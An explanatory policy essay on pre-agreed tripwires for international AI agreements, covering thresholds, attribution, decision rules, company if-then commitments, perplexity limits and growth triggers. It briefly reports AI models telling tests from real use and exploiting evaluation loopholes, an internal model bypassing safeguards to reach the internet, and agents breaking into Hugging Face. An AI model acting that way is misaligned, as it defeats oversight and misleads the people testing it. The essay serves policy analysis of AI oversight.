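# Tripwires for international AI agreements: setting growth, unemployment and security thresholds in advance

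## What a tripwire is and why governments might commit to one in advance

In AI policy, a tripwire is a measurable condition that governments choose in advance and that commits them to an agreed response if it is met. Governments could use tripwires in alignment agreements, in which states agree to slow, test or secure advanced AI until its developers can show that it acts as people intend. A government that would refuse such limits today might promise to accept them later if AI pushed economic growth or unemployment past a stated figure, or if someone used AI to carry out a serious cyber or biological attack.

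Such a promise is attractive because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible by the time the evidence arrived. It suggested that early-warning systems, which trigger specific measures when new evidence appears, may reduce the dilemma. Such a tripwire cannot remove the dilemma, because it does not produce better evidence. Governments must still argue about how much evidence is enough, but they do so before the evidence comes in.

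### The six parts

A complete tripwire has six parts. A town's flood plan, with invented figures, illustrates all of them.

| Part | What it settles | In the flood plan |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What officials watch | The height of the river at the bridge |
| Threshold | The value that matters | Four metres |
| Attribution rule | Which causes count | Rain counts; a planned release from the dam does not |
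| Declaring body | Who announces the crossing | The weather service |
| Response | What must follow | The town closes the river road and opens shelters |
| Release condition | When the response ends | The river stays below 3.5 metres for a day |

In 2020 OCHA, the United Nations' humanitarian coordination office, piloted a scheme like this in Bangladesh, paying for help before the monsoon floods arrived. According to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, the UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan on 26 June. On 4 July a ten-day forecast reached the first trigger, which automatically released money to the aid agencies, and full activation followed on 11 July without anyone having to negotiate in those two weeks over whether the river was high enough.

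Flood planners can almost ignore the attribution rule because high water does the same damage whatever caused it. Attribution is the hard part of an AI tripwire. Unemployment may rise because AI replaces workers or because a central bank has raised interest rates, and restraints on AI would not address the second cause.

Negotiators tend to neglect the release condition, which sets when a restriction ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a single dissatisfied state may leave. Finke proposes four tests for a good release condition: it should track the real risk, all parties should be able to verify it, it should leave states enough sovereignty that they will sign,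 and it should have a precedent. These tests apply equally well to the condition that starts a restriction. Finke notes that the first two conflict, and economic triggers are an example. Any statistical office can report the unemployment rate, but that rate reveals little about AI. Governments care about the part of unemployment that would not exist without AI, which no survey measures directly.

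### What to watch

A leading indicator changes before a harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. For a flood, rain upstream is a leading indicator and insurance claims are a lagging one. A test in which an AI model helps a novice through the steps of making a pathogen would be a leading indicator of a biological attack. The unemployment rate is a lagging indicator, because firms may stop hiring long before a statistical office counts the people who failed to find work.

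Leading indicators give governments more time to act, but they are less reliable. The Bangladesh scheme dealt with this by using the early forecast to trigger preparations and a second forecasting model to govern the distribution of aid. An AI agreement could work the same way, so that a worrying test result would bring in inspectors but training would stop only on firmer evidence.

A trigger can be set on a level or on a rate of change. The US National Weather Service uses levels for rivers: at "action stage" high water is a nuisance, at minor flood stage some property floods, and at moderate flood stage the water reaches buildings and main roads. A rate trigger would go off if the river rose by half a metre in an hour, however low it was at the start. One advantage of rates for international agreements is that they allow for countries' different starting points, since 8% unemployment may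 be disastrous for one signatory and ordinary for another. But rates fluctuate from one reading to the next, and a harm that builds slowly enough never sets off a rate trigger. An agreement that uses both kinds of trigger covers more cases but is also more likely to be set off by chance.

Any indicator can fail in two ways. It can cross the threshold when there is no danger, which is a false alarm, or fail to cross it when there is, which is a missed alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, and only a better indicator reduces both.

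### Where to put the threshold

How many false alarms are worth tolerating? Weather forecasters have worked on this question since the early twentieth century, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives their basic rule. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent, and p the probability of the danger. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L if the danger comes and nothing if it does not, so on average it costs p × L. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when C is smaller than p × L, which is to say when

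p > C/L.

Suppose a pause in AI development would cause a loss of 1 (in any unit) and prevent a loss of 20. The government should then pause if the probability of the larger loss is above a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. At a probability of 3%, waiting leads to an average loss of 0.6 and pausing to a loss of 1, so the government should wait. At 10%, the average loss from waiting is 2, so it should pause.

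A second government that puts the preventable loss at 100 has a threshold of 1%. A third, which thinks that talk of catastrophe is overblown and puts the loss at 4, has a threshold of 25%. If all three agree that the probability is 4%, only the second will act. Much of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous AI is may come from different estimates of the preventable loss, and more research on the probability will not settle it. Negotiators can still agree on a threshold without agreeing on the reasons for it.

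The ratios that Richardson collects from ordinary business are low: 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins, and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards. An orchard owner at the bottom of that range should protect the crop when the chance of damage is one in fifty, even though the protection will prove unnecessary 49 times out of 50. Similarly, even with perfect estimates of p, an alarm that only just crosses the 5% threshold above will be false nineteen times in twenty. A government that signs such a tripwire has to be ready to defend those false alarms. By contrast, the National Weather Service issues its warnings and advisories when confidence exceeds 80%, so a user whose protection costs little compared with the possible loss should not wait for one.

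The simple rule's assumptions fit AI less well than they fit roads. One is that acting prevents the whole loss. When acting prevents only part of it, Richardson's general version divides the cost by that part. If a pause binds only some developers and so averts half of the loss of 20, the threshold doubles to 10%, so nobody can sensibly set the threshold before knowing what response it will trigger. The rule also minimises average expense over many occasions, which suits a highways department facing a hundred icy nights, but governments may face the AI decision only once. Richardson shows that users who fear a large immediate loss should act at probabilities lower than C/L, and he thinks most users are probably like this.

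To apply the rule, officials must also estimate the probability of danger from an indicator. In Bangladesh, the Centre for Humanitarian Data checked the two forecasting models against past floods, and the agencies revised their thresholds based on the results. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger has a prior probability of 1%, and that the indicator crosses its threshold in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it is not. A crossing then raises the probability to about 7.5% (0.008 divided by 0.107), enough to act under the 5% rule. But even a tripwire that catches most real dangers can be useless if recessions and other shocks also set it off. If these shocks make the indicator cross in 20% of the harmless cases, a crossing raises the probability only to 3.9%, and the government should wait.

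### The case for committing beforehand

Governments might commit in advance, rather than plan privately and decide when a threshold is crossed, partly because bargaining is easier before anyone knows who will lose. A state that cannot tell whether its own companies will be ahead at that point has to ask whether it could accept the rule either way. In AI, governments have some idea of who will be ahead. Finke assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and both governments can guess whom a limit would hurt more this year. They can guess much less well about five years from now, which is a reason to negotiate early and about thresholds that are still years away.

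*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London institute Chatham House, argues that states can draft a text before a crisis, while the pressure is low, and put off disputes over enforcement and sovereignty. Its example is an American-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The draft was ready years before governments aligned behind it in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. This is good evidence for preparing a text in advance but weaker evidence for committing to one in advance, since no government was obliged to use the draft.

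The argument for a binding commitment is that companies and governments will be tempted to ignore a capability threshold once an AI system crosses it, because that system will probably be worth more to its owner, and to its owner's government, than any before it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed to reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as a sign that companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises that nobody enforces. It also warned that if legislators start work only after a threshold is crossed, and then need 24 months, the law may come too late. With a prior commitment, an official who wants to do nothing must say so and give reasons. In the Bangladesh scheme, for example, *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability* explains that the trigger makes action the default, with a discretionary mechanism for stopping it, whereas in traditional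 relief someone has to start the process.

Conditional promises also suit people who disagree about the future. Transformer makes this case for the if-then commitments that Holden Karnofsky and others proposed for AI companies, arguing that someone who thinks dangerous capabilities will never appear expects never to have to act on the commitments.

### The case against

The obvious risk is that governments choose the wrong threshold or the wrong indicator. Transformer was sympathetic to the idea of tripwires but thought it premature to write particular triggers into law, because too little was known about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them and what to do about them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that thresholds are often imperfect but treats them as necessary, and recommends that policymakers keep the ability to change both the values and the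 metrics. That is sensible for a state legislature, but in a treaty it brings back the problem of temptation, because a clause that lets the parties correct a mistake also lets them raise the threshold the week before they would cross it. Requiring long notice for any change, and barring changes while the indicator is close to the threshold, would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

Companies will also adjust their behaviour to whatever threshold governments choose. Finke expects firms with money at stake to work towards satisfying a release condition whatever its purpose, and the same firms would have a strong reason to keep an indicator just short of its threshold. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

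This adds to the other main objection, that people will read an uncrossed tripwire as permission to continue. Transformer counts it as a merit that development "can continue unabated" if no dangerous capability appears. Whether it is a merit depends on how often a real danger would cross the tripwire. With the invented numbers above (a crossing in 80% of real dangers and 10% of harmless cases), an uncrossed tripwire lowers the probability of danger from 1% to about 0.2%. If the indicator catches only 20% of real dangers, the probability falls only to about 0.9%, which is little reassurance, yet a minister would see the same uncrossed tripwire in both cases. An agreement can guard against this by stating that existing safety duties also apply below the threshold, and by publishing an estimate of how many real dangers the indicator would miss.

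### Crises, and what a tripwire could add to them

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing in March 2026, doubt that foresight will produce much international AI governance. They describe a deadlock in which the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential models. They argue that durable regimes more often follow disasters. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks.

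They do not claim that a disaster is enough. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. COVID-19 caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths but led to few lasting international arrangements. They argue that the financial crisis met four conditions that the pandemic did not: it hurt the major powers alike, institutions already existed, people understood the cause, and someone had the authority to act. They therefore recommend preparing for the next crisis with treaties ready for use, agreed red lines and national emergency powers that take effect under defined trigger conditions, though they call the whole approach second-best.

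Three case studies of crises cannot show how often governments reach agreement in calm times, and the Kigali Amendment, by their account, needed political alignment but no catastrophe. Still, the pattern of agreements following crises is plausible enough that anyone designing a tripwire should ask what it would change. A tripwire could itself result from a crisis. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to score the world's largest banks, and a score above a set threshold now automatically brings heavier supervision and extra capital requirements.

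During the pandemic, governments quarrelled over where the virus came from and whom to blame, which hindered a common response. A tripwire agreed before a crisis might avoid this if it included an attribution rule and a body trusted to apply it, because governments would have settled in advance what evidence counts. A tripwire could also trigger the response after a smaller event, such as a failed attack or an alarming test, so that governments act before a disaster happens. The deadlock also makes a tripwire hard to agree on, though it is easier for governments to promise a response they may never have to carry out than to accept a limit that applies immediately.

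The difference may be largest for the economic triggers. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the crises that change policy are sudden and highly visible, and a labour market that worsens by a few tenths of a point each quarter is neither. They cite climate change, where slow harm and disputed causes have led to commitments too small for the problem. A threshold creates a definite date for responding to a slow change, because the signatories have to act or openly break their word when the statistical office publishes a figure that crosses it.

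## AI companies' if-then commitments and what happened when thresholds were reached

Governments have little experience of tripwires for AI, but the leading AI companies have been writing their own since late 2023. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind each published a framework that links dangerous capabilities to protections the company must have ready. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reached thresholds in their own frameworks or could not rule out that they had. Their behaviour is useful evidence of how well companies keep such commitments under commercial pressure, but it comes from only two companies, which wrote and enforced the rules and ran the tests themselves.

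### Karnofsky's scheme and its cheap tests

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer promises to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if they are not. Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His main example is advice on chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those people want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone who wants to make them.

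The tripwire in this example is defined by an attacker who has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses it if its advice gives that person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice means pausing development as the model approaches the tripwire.

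An if-then commitment covers most of the six parts of a tripwire. Attribution is easier than it is for unemployment, because testers examine the model itself. The restriction ends when the protections are ready. Karnofsky left the question of who declares that a threshold has been reached for later. Companies would judge their own models at first, and he hoped outside auditors and then regulators would take over within a few years.

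The most direct test would give some novices the model and others only search engines and textbooks, then count how many in each group produced a weapon. Nobody can run it safely, so Karnofsky describes a series of substitutes. In the most demanding, novices attempt laboratory tasks as difficult as the hardest steps of weapon-making, but with a harmless organism. In another, a human expert plays a future AI and advises novices over chat. Researchers then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests, such as asking a model to diagnose a problem from a photograph of a participant's work. In the cheapest tests, researchers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

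A simple test is informative mainly when the model fails it. Answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through building a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably well below the tripwire, but a good result doesn't show whether the model has reached it. Once models pass the simple tests, the company needs harder ones. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) called the hardest test that anyone could run within a year or so a "limit eval". A model that passes it might still lack the dangerous capability, but there would be no practical way left to find out, and he thinks the developer should then act as if the capability were present.

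Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that the protections become compulsory when tests suggest that the capability is near. The buffer gives the developer time to prepare but causes more false alarms. Tests can also miss the capability, since a model that seems harmless may show it when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it better tools.

The second paper proposes six candidate tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for low-cost mass persuasion, and one for automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. Karnofsky looked for capabilities with a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He thought if-then commitments suited discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up through many small incidents, for which noticing and reacting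 might work better than committing in advance. If he is right, these commitments suit economic triggers less well than security ones.

He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. To protect careful companies from careless ones, he suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its commitments if a rival that had made none was close to building a more capable model.

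### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic set out its if-then commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the wording Karnofsky quoted in 2024, "each ASL requires more stringent safety, security, and operational measures than the previous one". Anthropic also committed to pausing deployment and development as needed to meet the levels' requirements.

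The first real test went fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make weapons. Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January to work on the policy, believes it made Anthropic's models harder to "jailbreak" (trick into answering forbidden requests) than they would otherwise have been (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public goal with a named officer behind it gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is less sure that the result justified all the effort.

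The next levels were much harder to meet. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protecting the weights from state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

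On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The protections it had promised to have in place before going further became recommendations for the whole industry. The company itself now promises to publish Risk Reports, which describe the current level of danger, and a Roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic writes that the roadmaps "are subject to change" and that it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal "because we simply can't execute". Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it did to warn the public.

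Karnofsky led the work on the new version and defends it in a personal capacity. His first reason is that a pause by one company would achieve little, because some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity. His second is that the evidence of risk can fall into what he calls the "grey zone". When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it could not show that the risk was low, but more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped work in that zone would seem to be raising a false alarm. The METR text that introduced these policies assumed that a company invoking its escape clause could point to immediate catastrophic risk, and Karnofsky now considers that assumption a mistake.

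His third reason matters most for treaty designers. Declaring that a model had reached the next level could have seriously damaged the company, and he felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Critics worry that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, that the first company to drop a pledge invites others to follow, and that regulators will dismiss safety promises as empty. Karnofsky grants that the first worry is partly fair. He responds to the other two by arguing that no leading company would have slowed down significantly because of such a policy, so admitting this early is better than abandoning the promise at the last moment.

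Karnofsky's reply is candid, but if he is right, the pause was never a working tripwire, and a government that relied on it in 2024 was counting on something the company would not have done. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, including when other developers made no similar commitments, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. His point about pressure on the assessors is convincing, but it does not show that Anthropic had to drop the penalty. The company could have kept the penalty and given the assessment to people who would not suffer from it.

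In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism through which AI developers and governments could slow or pause development together (Quartz, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism is fair in that the pledge doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow or pause alone. But a conditional offer can still be useful if someone creates the arrangement that would satisfy its condition, and an international agreement might do that.

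### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally scored models as low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories, including cyber attacks. Under the version Karnofsky described in 2024, the company would release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and would continue to develop only those that scored "high" or below. He therefore took a "critical" score to mean a pause in development.

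In August 2026 OpenAI approached that level with the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. The dates below come from the company's *Path to Astra* and *GPT-6 Astra* (both September 2026) and from reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls |
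| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow; the public version refuses advanced cyber requests |
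| By 25 September | Paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | Press reports said that it had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI acted on 7 August, before it was certain that the model had reached the Critical level, which is how Karnofsky's buffer should work. Reaching that level changed who could use the model's cyber abilities and how OpenAI handled the model internally. It did not keep the model off the market for long, since the first customers received it 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement and two days after the formal designation.

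The Critical level once meant a pause in development but came to permit a restricted release. Whether the original rule would have allowed this depends on the phrase "after safeguards". OpenAI could argue that a model with Critical abilities scores much lower once it refuses dangerous requests and only vetted testers can use its remaining abilities. Outsiders would have to trust the company's assessment of those safeguards. OpenAI has also revised the framework since 2024, so the older wording did not bind it in 2026.

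The broadest pause followed an incident in which an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. The August measures had also come soon after an incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In these cases the company seems to have responded at least as strongly to what its models had done as to a score on its own scale, which suggests that a tripwire agreement should cover incidents as well as test results.

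### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026 both companies proposed rules that would also bind their competitors. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he is convinced that the industry must slow down, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The indicator in this conditional promise is the company's own opinion, and without a stated test nobody outside the company could tell when Anthropic should stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

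Amodei's more concrete measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on every leading developer. UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that the legal wait would start at about 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model, and that an agency could extend it. Amodei fears that AI systems will soon be able to build their own successors without people, and describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

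*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of a waiting period using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei had written of the benefits of gaining "even an extra year or two". The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the reasoning holds as long as each new AI model is only a little better than the last.

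The waiting period is more like a speed limit than a tripwire, because it applies after each frontier model whether or not the model shows a dangerous ability. Amodei has also proposed a true tripwire. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, quotes him as favouring "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. UA.News reports that he would let a regulator set the thresholds. This proposal resembles the pause that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would apply to everyone by law.

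Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is sufficient. It also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and so believes that the schedule did change in some way. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company. These evaluators could settle such doubts in future if they can see training schedules.

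### OpenAI's stepped limits and the perplexity measure

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. They do not say what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

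As the indicator, they favour perplexity, alongside other tests. It measures how well a model predicts text. Testers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. For N tokens, log-perplexity is the average

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/N, where n = N,

and a lower value means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what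 they will be.

The case for perplexity is that it has improved along with general ability for years, while ordinary benchmarks go out of date. It also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. Pachocki also suggests a condition for lifting the first limit, which none of the treaties Finke reviewed has. Developers would stay within that limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

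Comparing laboratories is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of all the −ln p terms) of 80. If the first model divides the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second divides it into 125, its log-perplexity is 0.64. A common limit of 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first, even though their models are equally good. OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be easy, and for this problem it is, since testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

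Other differences are harder to remove. Developers train on different data, so a text that suits one model may not suit another. Pachocki's published figures come from OpenAI's private computer code, so outsiders cannot check the figures or score a rival's model on the same code. A neutral body could hold one secret text for all the tests, but the developers would first have to agree on its contents.

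Even perfectly comparable perplexity scores would not capture all of the danger. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. He also expects that as scores approach their unknown floor, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in ability, so equally spaced thresholds would allow bigger and bigger jumps. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, suspects that a developer could deliberately worsen its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, according to the PYMNTS article *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For now, perplexity would work better as one of several early warnings than as the sole condition for stopping.

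### Has AI already passed the old thresholds?

AI systems have passed some of the warning signs that people wrote down years ago. One could treat these as retroactive commitments and argue that the response is already due. This argument has some force, because people chose the thresholds before they knew which products and profits would be at stake.

The criticism is strongest against OpenAI, which defined a Critical level and later declared that its own model had reached it. The company should have to explain why the response became milder over the same period. Safeguards may have improved, or the first rule may have been too strict.

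The case against Anthropic is weaker because the company activated ASL-3 and put the promised protections in place, so it has met its commitment for that threshold. An if-then commitment requires a particular response, so the fact that a model has crossed a threshold does not by itself mean the developer should stop.

Karnofsky's six tripwires are weaker still as commitments. He offered them as a sketch for discussion, and they bound no government or company. One was the ability to "dramatically accelerate" AI research. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attribute much of this to AI itself. Readers would disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic, so negotiators who want to rely on a threshold years later need a number in the original text.

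Old thresholds can also be wrong. Pachocki notes that models had largely exhausted GPT-2-era benchmarks by the time of GPT-4. A tripwire based on those benchmarks would have gone off in 2023, and few people would now say that GPT-4 justified halting the industry. Considering only the past warnings that look wise today would lead us to overestimate how good such warnings are.

Looking back is more useful for testing a proposed threshold than for enforcing an old one. Before signing an agreement, governments could apply the threshold to past models to see when it would have been triggered, much as the Bangladesh agencies checked their flood forecasts. On Pachocki's figures, a limit at 0.90 would have allowed GPT-4 but stopped its more predictive successors, while a limit at 0.80 would have taken effect just before the recent advances in mathematics and cyber security. He stresses that nobody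 knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so a threshold that fits past models gives only limited assurance about future ones. Regulators could also require any company that changes a threshold to publish what the old version would have required of its current models. The company could still make the change, but everyone would see what it gained by doing so.

### What rivalry does to the promise

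According to WPXI, Amodei says the gap between rival American developers is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models no more than six to twelve months. A company with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and stay ahead, but it would lose its position if it paused for two years to secure its weights against foreign intelligence services. This suggests that companies will keep promises that delay them by weeks and rewrite those that could delay them by years.

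OpenAI's August training pause lasted two weeks, and Anthropic announced a six-week delay and a 14-day wait. The promise that Anthropic dropped might have required a pause of years. Karnofsky would say that the company was correcting a badly designed policy, and some of the changes did make it stricter, since the Risk Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But publishing a report sets a company back far less against its rivals than stopping a training run does. The record fits both Karnofsky's explanation and competitive pressure, and under either one, a government should not count on a company to make a long pause alone.

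A national law would help because it would delay all domestic competitors together. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day wait would fit within an American lead of six to twelve months over China, but a much longer delay would not. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and concludes that this probably requires international coordination. People who expect to solve the safety problems sooner will see less need for a treaty, so part of the disagreement over how many countries must join is about how long the safety work will take.

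A treaty could also require the other parties' consent before any party changes its commitment. But it would not remove the pressure that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic. A government whose companies are about to cross a threshold will want the tests to show that they have not crossed it. If it also controls the tests, it could influence the results instead of changing the commitment.

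## A growth trigger: how fast would GDP have to rise?

A growth trigger would rely on measurements from statistical offices instead of AI companies. These offices publish gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, on a fixed schedule, and they don't sell AI models. But governments normally want more growth, so a treaty would need a good reason to treat it as a warning sign.

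### Why good news might be an alarm

Fast growth would leave legislatures, courts and schools little time to adjust. An economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, or roughly a generation. At 30% a year, it doubles in less than three. A treaty that took five years to negotiate would then apply to an economy almost four times as large as when talks began. Growth that fast would also be evidence that machines were doing most kinds of work, probably including AI research, since it is hard to see how a rich country could achieve it otherwise.

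The obvious objection to a growth trigger is that no government will restrain a boom. David Sacks, a member of the US president's council of science advisers, wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" when American growth was only 2% (quoted in Stocktwits, *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*, 2026). After growth reached 3.4% that autumn, President Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well" (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026).

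This objection is serious under the decision rule p > C/L, because much of the cost C of a pause is forgone growth, so C is highest just when a growth trigger goes off. Suppose a one-year pause removes whatever AI was adding to a $30 trillion economy. If AI was adding one percentage point, the pause costs $300 billion. If it was adding seven, the pause costs $2.1 trillion, and for the same L the danger has to be seven times as probable before pausing is worthwhile. The preventable loss L may also have grown, because more powerful AI can do more damage, but a finance minister with record tax receipts may be hard to persuade of that. A growth trigger is therefore a poor basis for an automatic halt, but it suits responses that cost little compared with the boom, such as admitting inspectors to AI laboratories or opening negotiations on a limit.

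### Three candidate thresholds

Negotiators might consider thresholds of about 5%, 10% and 30% a year. The table compares them with ordinary growth.

| Annual growth | Growth needed in each quarter | Time for the economy to double | Size after five years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7% | 23 years | 116 |
| 5% | 1.2% | 14 years | 128 |
| 10% | 2.4% | 7 years | 161 |
| 30% | 6.8% | 2.6 years | 371 |

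US GDP has grown by an average of 3.1% a year since 1947, according to *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post on Econbrowser, a blog run by academic economists. Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900.

A threshold of 5% is too low because economies can grow that fast without AI. US growth passed 5% in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, and in the spring of 1978 the US economy grew at an annualised rate of about 16%. A single figure would also treat countries very unequally. China grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades, so an agreement would have to set the threshold relative to each country's recent average.

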